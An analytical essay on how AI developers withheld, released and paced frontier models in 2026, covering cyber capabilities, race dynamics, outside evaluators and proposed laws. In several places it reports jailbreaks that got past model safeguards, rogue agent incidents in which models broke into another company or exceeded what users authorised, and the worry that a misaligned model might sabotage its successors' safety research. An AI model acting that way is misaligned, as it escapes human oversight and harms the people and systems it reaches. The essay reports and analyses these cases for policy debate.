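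Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two of the incidents reported in July. It had earlier delayed its own staff's access to Mythos Preview. According to the system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model's abilities and test results, the company spent 24 hours reviewing an early version's alignment before making it widely available internally, which it had never done before. The review was short compared with the months the public had to wait, although Anthropic can monitor its own staff more closely than millions of customers.

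The same document states that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to withhold the model. Anthropic's leaders therefore made the best-known withholding decision of 2026 on their own judgement, without formally relying on the thresholds the company had spent three years refining.

### GPT-2

The practice began with a far weaker model, GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI published a paper and a version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It also hoped the delay would give researchers time to discuss how to publish such work, and said it wasn't sure it had made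 the right decision. Amodei was then OpenAI's research director, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic with him, was its policy director.

OpenAI released the rest in stages. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement. Between stages, the company looked for signs of misuse and let outside partners study versions the public didn't have. This approach works only if misuse of a small model appears within a few months and gives some idea of how people would misuse a larger one.

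Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues described the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In a study at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of news articles written by GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half its size and 6.07 for one about a quarter its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on without other checks. But OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2.

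Critics had accused OpenAI of hype from the start. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning professor at Caltech, complained that the company was spreading fear and making its research harder to reproduce. The lack of misuse partly supports this criticism, although it could also mean that the delay worked. The small difference in persuasiveness between the two largest versions is stronger evidence, because it means the last stage of the delay held back very little.

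The delay would have been hard to extend anyway. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own version of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI had withheld the parameters but published the method, so others could reproduce the model if they were willing to pay for a training run. Much of the misuse OpenAI had predicted happened years later, with better models.

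### Checking the claims about Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Over the previous few weeks, its staff had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free usage.

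Critics immediately raised the charge of hype again. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who disliked hearing about a powerful model that outsiders couldn't evaluate, and who found it unclear what part people had played in the discoveries. When a developer says that a model is too dangerous to release, the people best placed to doubt the claim usually can't test it.

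Anthropic partly addressed the problem with cryptography. It couldn't safely publish unrepaired flaws, so for many of them it published a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Nobody can reconstruct the description from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had that exact finding in April. The method can't show how much human help the model needed, or whether a cheaper model would have found the same flaw.

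Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was able to test the model itself and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

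The fullest outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), came out in June. It combined about 15 tests into a single index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. The index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's competing model, GPT-5.5, about three months ahead.

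They were much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had paid for an enormous amount of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, widely used software that its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than those tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage here is probably that it saves people time by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

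Attackers gain a lot from a model that is good at exploiting flaws, because a published patch shows them where the flaw was, and a fast model leaves users less time to install the patch. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, and older models could perhaps have done much of that work if somebody had paid for it. Epoch AI's review therefore gives good support for keeping Mythos Preview away from attackers, but weaker support for the claim that defenders needed this particular model. The $100 million may have helped defenders as much as the model did.

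### Claude Fable 5 and the November halt

On 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that it said it had made safe for general use. When a customer asks about certain risky subjects, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards, only to vetted organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in under three months. But Anthropic had said in April that it would try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

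Within days, researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to deny Fable to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The company said it could comply only by suspending the model for every customer.

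Anthropic replied that probably no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that Fable's safeguards were much more effective than any before them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, answered that Anthropic thought the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so an easy way around them would bring that danger back. They can both be right, since the best safeguards so far may still be too weak for the most capable hacking model ever sold. Whether they were too weak depends largely on how hard the jailbreak was to find and how much of the model's ability it unlocked.

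Anthropic could withdraw Fable because customers used it on the company's computers, whereas OpenAI couldn't have recalled GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. By 1 September, Anthropic was selling an upgraded Fable 5.1 to the public while still limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, had called for governments to be able to block or reverse a release. It would tie this power to independent testing for four specific risks and add protections against arbitrary decisions. The order against Fable used export-control powers instead, and it shows how abruptly a government can end a release when it has no agreed test to apply.

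Anthropic resumed withholding models on 30 November, when Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models along with the delay in pretraining, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. The pause doesn't affect models already on sale. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse must meet a higher standard before the pause ends. Without a published measure, such as how many hours of expert effort a jailbreak should take, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has met that standard.

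This condition also covers only one kind of failure. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model went beyond what users had authorised, and a better filter for malicious customers would not have fixed that. If one of Anthropic's unreleased models has a similar fault, the company will need a separate reason to keep withholding it.

### The model at work inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, examines the risks of developers using unreleased models internally. It points out that developers have their best models before anyone else does and have strong reasons to use them for AI research. Most outside scrutiny comes only with a release, so the most capable model in existence may spend months with access to a company's code and computing power while almost nobody outside knows what it can do.

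Apollo Research saw two dangers in this. A misaligned model could interfere with its successors, or with the research meant to keep them safe, before anyone noticed. Even if the model behaved perfectly, AI-driven research could give one company so much capability so quickly that governments and the public had no time to respond. Apollo Research wanted developers to extend their safety policies to internal use, restrict who could use a new model and for what, and tell governments about the model's abilities.

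In 2025 much of this was a warning about the future, but Mythos was soon a real example. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei has since said Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. In March, the company was already asking its research staff how much Mythos Preview increased their output. The public learned about the model in April and got a version of it in June.

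The amount of capability that such a delay hides depends on how fast models are improving. At Epoch AI's estimate of 14 capability-index points a year, a four-month delay puts the developer

$$14 \times \frac{4}{12} \approx 4.7$$

points ahead of what the public can see. If progress doubled in speed, the same delay would hide more than nine points. A developer that wants to keep the public equally well informed would therefore have to tell people about its models sooner as research sped up, even if it released them no sooner.

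Government scrutiny still depends largely on release. An executive order that President Trump signed in early June asks companies to give new models to the US government 30 days before general release, so it doesn't apply to models that companies keep internal. California's SB 53, however, requires large developers to give the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Amodei's November proposals would extend mandatory risk assessments to internal models nationwide.

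One defence of withholding is that immediate release would not reduce the risk of sabotage or runaway research, because the company would still use the model internally. Apollo Research objected mainly to the secrecy, which a developer can reduce without selling the model. Anthropic published a long account of Mythos Preview's behaviour and let AISI test the model, but it could have done both earlier. The 14-day wait it has since adopted restricts only research on making models more capable.

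Fable 5 raised a similar problem after its release. Anthropic had designed it not to help customers with some of the work of building frontier models, because it worried about faster AI development. At first Fable was set up to pass such requests to a weaker model without telling customers, but Anthropic dropped the secrecy after complaints. Its own researchers were meanwhile using models of the same class to build the next ones. If the aim is to slow dangerous research, it is odd to restrict everyone except a company doing some of the fastest research. Critics suspected a commercial motive, but the restriction would create this imbalance even if Anthropic's only concern was safety.

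### Who gets access

Withholding a model from the public also means choosing who may use it. The Chinese developer Z.ai objected to this in August when it announced a competing model, GLM-5.3, arguing that open-source programmers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Z.ai had a product to promote, but the complaint is reasonable. Anthropic's launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world, and two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security services.

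Anthropic's best reply is that these companies maintain software that billions of people use, so fixing it protects far more people than the partners themselves. It gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and had added about 150 more organisations by mid-June. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. But access may not be enough for a small team, which has fewer skilled people than a large company. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users found they still needed such people to direct these models and check their results.

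The restricted group also included users whose purpose was not defensive. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Financial Times reported in June that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks. Foreign organisations outside the programme therefore faced a stronger attacker without having the same tool for defence, though some people will think this a proper use of the model by a democratic government.

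### How long the defenders' head start lasted

Defenders have a head start from the day they get a model until attackers can use something equally good. Attackers could get it from the original developer, if it releases the model without adequate safeguards, or from a rival. The length of the head start is therefore

$$H = \min(t_{\text{release}},\, t_{\text{rival}}) - t_{\text{defenders}},$$

where $t_{\text{defenders}}$ is the date on which defenders get access and the other two are the dates on which attackers could get the ability from each source. The table gives the main candidates for the end of the head start, counted from 7 April 2026. Some partners had used the model for several weeks before then.

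| Date | What happened | Weeks after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | AISI reports that GPT-5.5 is close to Mythos Preview | 3 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with safeguards | 9 |
| Mid-June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 for anyone to download | 10 |
| Late August | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3 for anyone to download | 20 |

Axios concluded in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) that the head start was disappearing faster than expected, after GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. But a difference of one success in ten attempts means very little. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in AISI's May tests. It also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before.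 Epoch AI says the partners had been using this stronger version since April. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 on its own computers, where it could watch for misuse and block it.

GLM-5.2 was a more serious challenge because it was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its parameters, remove its safeguards and run it in private. SecureWorld's *Alert* cites tests in which it performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding flaws in targeted searches. If that ability was what mattered, the head start lasted about ten weeks. On broader hacking tests, however, the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which predates Mythos. These results agree with Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos Preview stood out more at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

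GLM-5.3 closed most of the remaining gap. In Anthropic's tests on one set of real flaws, it produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). A difference that small could easily be chance. The newer Mythos 5 was still well ahead in a comparison by Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3. Z.ai also withheld its model, but only for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anthropic's researchers later used simple techniques to get past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They acknowledge in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that the rival models Glasswing was preparing for have arrived.

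Defenders therefore had a head start of about 20 weeks, or slightly less than five months, against complete attacks. This is consistent with AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which puts the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Withholding directly accounts for only the first nine weeks. For the rest, defenders relied on Fable's safeguards, and the June jailbreak may have given some attackers an earlier start.

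Glasswing's partners used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Attackers can exploit a flaw until someone writes a fix and users install it, and hospitals, factories and small companies are often slow to install fixes. The number of flaws found therefore overstates how much safer computers were by late August, though fixing even some of them early is much better than starting when the attacks begin.

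Amodei says Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company might have achieved more protection without giving up more. It had Mythos-class models in February, so giving defenders access a month earlier could have lengthened their head start by about a fifth, provided the early versions were good enough to be useful. Once attackers could download GLM-5.3, delaying Fable further would have protected only against the abilities that GLM-5.3 still lacked. The same limits apply to the models that Anthropic is holding back now. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, the November halt can give defenders at most about that long, and only if Anthropic lets them use the new models in the meantime, as it has promised through its October access programme.

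## Whether one developer's restraint slows its rivals

The head start that Anthropic gave defenders lasted only until other developers had models about as good as Mythos, and a delay in training also helps only until rivals catch up. If a careful company slows down and its rivals don't, it loses customers, staff and eventually the money to buy chips. A company that took fewer precautions then has the most capable model, and the world gets that model almost as soon as it would have without the delay. Anthropic used this argument in February 2026 to justify dropping its promise to pause.

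The argument assumes that rivals are close behind, that they are less careful, and that they carry on as before when one company slows down. Few people dispute that rivals are close behind, and most of the disagreement is about how they respond.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, then chooses a level of safety $s$ from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c-s$ wins, so taking precautions reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is the winner's own level of safety.

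A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At $e=0$ it doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are $n$ teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth $se$, so the team gains about $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely for no benefit, at a cost of $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, at

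$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If $\mu/(en)$ is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is $1-\mu/(en)$. Adding teams raises this chance because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. Greater enmity also raises it because losing to a rival is worse for each team.

With $\mu=1$ and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%, or 60% if they are only half as hostile. The table also gives results for teams that know more about each other.

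| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by $e$, so a smaller lead means less caution. This is a reason against publishing capability scores, although nobody could check an agreement to slow down without such information.

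The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with a single winner, while real developers release one AI system after another and can learn from a rival's accident. The model also assumes that all safety work puts a developer at a disadvantage, though customers sometimes pay for it.

### When one team stops racing

Armstrong and colleagues don't work out what happens if one team is completely careful whatever the others do, but their assumptions give an answer. Take two teams with $\mu=e=1$, and let one of them commit to $s=1$. If the other chooses a safety level $s$, it loses only when the careful team is more capable by at least $1-s$, which has a probability of $s^2/2$. Its expected payoff is

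$$s\left(1-\frac{s^2}{2}\right),$$

which is highest at $s=\sqrt{2/3}\approx 0.82$. The rival becomes more careful than before, because it no longer has to gamble to stay ahead. It wins two times out of three, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%.

With five teams, the same commitment helps much less, lowering the chance of disaster only from 80% to 75%. The other four teams still have to race each other, and they choose a safety level of almost exactly 0.25, as they would if the careful team had left.

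In this model, one developer's restraint helps a lot when it has one rival and very little when it has four. Late 2026 looks more like the second case, since Anthropic is competing with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in the United States alone. Restraint could increase the danger if the team that dropped back had been much more careful than the others while racing. Anthropic believes it is much more careful than its rivals, and this argument applies to it only if that is true.

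### The race to the top

Amodei thinks that rivals do respond. He describes a "race to the top", in which one company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure then pushes others to adopt them. Developers can copy each other's published safety techniques, and the public can oversee AI better when companies publish detailed analyses of its risks. He stresses that "race to the top" doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

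His main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

In terms of the racing model, Amodei claims that Anthropic reduces how much ground teams lose by being careful. If careful teams attracted better staff and more customers, and so lost only half as much ground by taking precautions, the effect would be the same as doubling $\mu$. With five hostile teams, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%.

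But he concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that such a company "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks this is a bad trade-off, especially since Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place. Mowshowitz also suspects that some recruits praise Anthropic's safety practices to fit in, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much applicants care about safety.

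Amodei claims that the industry is safer than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. As a rough guide to what this requires, going from four hostile teams to five in the model raises the chance of disaster from 75% to 80%. To cancel out the effect of its own entry, the fifth team would have to cut by a fifth the ground that every team loses through caution. Nobody has measured whether Anthropic has done this, and measuring it would be hard.

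### What rivals did in autumn 2026

After Amodei's September essay, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed pacing. The Indian Express lists their three companies as supporters and names as opponents President Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. On the day the essay appeared, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access that employees have.

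Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI and Anthropic also released stronger models in November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the "High" level for self-improvement in the company's own framework.

These releases show that two months of public agreement produced no slowdown that customers could see. They don't prove that the endorsements were insincere, because Google had probably begun training its October models before Amodei published his essay, and companies can keep training under pacing as he defines it. Google had a particular opportunity, because OpenAI had stopped work on its best models for 11 days shortly before the Gemini 4 releases began. It is too early to tell how rivals will respond to Anthropic's training delay, which Amodei announced only on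 30 November.

So far, companies have been quicker to copy measures that demand little of them than measures that demand a lot. Altman matched the evaluator pledge within a day, and making it required no sacrifice from him. The companies that took more demanding measures had their own reasons. OpenAI paused in August after its models had broken into another company, a month before Amodei called for any measures.

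### How much outside evaluators can see

A company will be more willing to slow down if it can trust that others are doing the same, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pacing. They would check whether a company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

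Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing what they cover. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, so the terms seem to have improved during the negotiations.

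METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the heavily redacted November report, came from an earlier, separate arrangement that let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't already public. METR had submitted about 100 pages, based on internal data and about 15 staff interviews. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR still said publicly, before Anthropic had published its own view, that the company appeared to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Outsiders could not have worked this out from Anthropic's public models.

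OpenAI's programme is much narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff work at OpenAI's offices and check how well the company's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list.

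OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. People would not usually call it normal access if an employee could speak only to approved colleagues.

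The evaluators' independence is another problem, since the companies choose them. Anthropic's first named partner was Accenture, a consultancy that it pays directly and already runs a joint business group with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that a group of evaluators had said in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR is a better test of the idea, and at Anthropic it has most of what Amodei promised. But a developer deciding whether to slow down would need equally good information about all its main rivals.

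### Agreements between companies

If developers could agree to slow down together, none would fall behind the others. American antitrust law makes this legally risky because it generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a good cause is not much of a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

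Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement. The Associated Press also reported, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

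Executives can express similar opinions in public without having made an agreement, and the companies' conduct that autumn hardly looked like a cartel restricting supply. The suit may still make their lawyers reluctant to let them discuss training schedules. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the problem for *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance, which would probably be enough to let companies share incident reports and testing methods. A joint limit on training is much closer to what the law prohibits, so companies would be unwise to rely on guidance alone.

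The companies' main agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Under the accord, each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the process. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a passage saying that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

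Nobody can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. Each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document sets no common testing method. Google and Meta's acceptance of the principle of outside checks is useful, but none of the four steps limits how fast anyone may develop AI, so a careful company still has reason to fear falling behind.

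### Legislation

A law would get round the antitrust problem, because companies that obey it are not making an agreement with each other. It would also bind developers that would rather not slow down. Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough, since one company that ignored the rules could endanger everybody. His November essay proposes five principles for a federal law:

1. Developers would assess a frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security before they start training it or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
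2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, hacking, loss-of-control and national security risks, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A new and much more capable model would have to wait before it could help build its successors.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds, and developers could not pass them without matching improvements in safety.

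The fifth principle would do the most to slow the whole industry, but it is also the vaguest. Diario TI notes that Amodei suggests no values for the thresholds. OpenAI's rival proposal, published hours later, relies instead on standards agreed between companies.

The law Amodei proposes would apply only to frontier developers, let states adopt stricter rules, and leave companies liable for the harm they cause. Anthropic had been circulating a different draft bill in Congress until Politico published it in October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, considers Amodei's essay very good but says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)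 that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He suggests that someone write the law the essay describes and see whether the company supports it.

Congress already has several proposals, which Transformer compared in December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's would require approval before an advanced model is released, but this would do little about models a company keeps for its own research.

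The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's fifth principle because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside the companies. But most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier rate, as METR estimates, those 18 months would bring about as much progress as three years at the earlier rate. If the law passed in December 2026, most of it would take effect in mid-2028, long after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei fears that agents could become catastrophically dangerous. Any slowdown during that period would therefore have to be voluntary or come from emergency legislation.

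### China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that the leading American models are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose Chinese developers are $L$ months behind and keep advancing at their present speed. If American companies stopped completely, the Chinese would catch up in $L$ months. If the Americans slowed to half speed, the Chinese would need $2L$ months, but by then the Americans would be $L$ months behind where they would otherwise have been. Either way, American companies can delay their progress by $L$ months before they lose their lead.

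A lead of 6 to 12 months allows at most the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, so he wants to slow Chinese developers as well. He supports stricter controls on exports of advanced chips and limits on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and he wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China. Pursuing all of these together will be difficult, because a government denied chips has reason to suspect that a proposed slowdown is meant to keep it behind.

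The calculation assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially when measured by China's ability to push the frontier forward by itself. A developer that learns from its rivals' published methods and finished models can follow closely without being able to lead. If this describes the Chinese companies, they would slow down somewhat when the Americans did, and an American slowdown would gain more than $L$ months. Chinese progress after a long American pause would show whether it does, but no pause has been long enough.

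Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. On the day he signed the accord, he said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and predicted that there would probably be no second place. That view corresponds to an enmity close to 1 in the racing model, the level at which teams take the greatest risks. A president who holds it will find it hard to accept any limit that China might break.

The Trump administration has nonetheless started to talk to China's government. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, a step Amodei applauded. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Voice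 of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement mentioned the agreement.

A channel for incidents could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Neither summit produced a limit on training or a way to check one. Still, two governments that have begun to exchange information about accidents are better placed to negotiate limits.

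### The case for a binding halt

Some critics think AI developers should stop rather than slow down. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who ought to stop. Amodei had seemed to him to be proposing 50 km/h. After reading the November essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that 85 would have been more accurate. He objects particularly to Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research. If six more generations of models separate self-improving AI from extremely powerful AI, as he assumes, these waits would add at most 84 days.

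Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, makes a similar complaint about the proposed law. He says that waits of 60 to 90 days are still too short, and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to deciding model by model what is safe enough to train or use, as Amodei's plan requires. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so regulators will sometimes approve a dangerous one, and companies will then carry on "with a stamp of approval". A regulator of ordinary products can learn from its mistakes and tighten the rules, but that may be impossible if the mistake is an AI that people can no longer control. On this view, it would be safer to prohibit the whole class of models until researchers understand them. The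 prohibition would have to cover every developer, because any that stopped alone would lose too much ground to its rivals. The AI Futures Project sets out its own proposal for coordination in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill along these lines, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive regulations. The bill would apply only to companies subject to American law.

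The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty meant to restrain developers worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the computing power used in training and verify this by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them. People could keep using existing AI. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, because developers could otherwise use better methods to make progress within the compute limit, which is the limit's main loophole. But this ban makes the treaty much harder to enforce, since inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than a few researchers. The institute says the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet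 exist.

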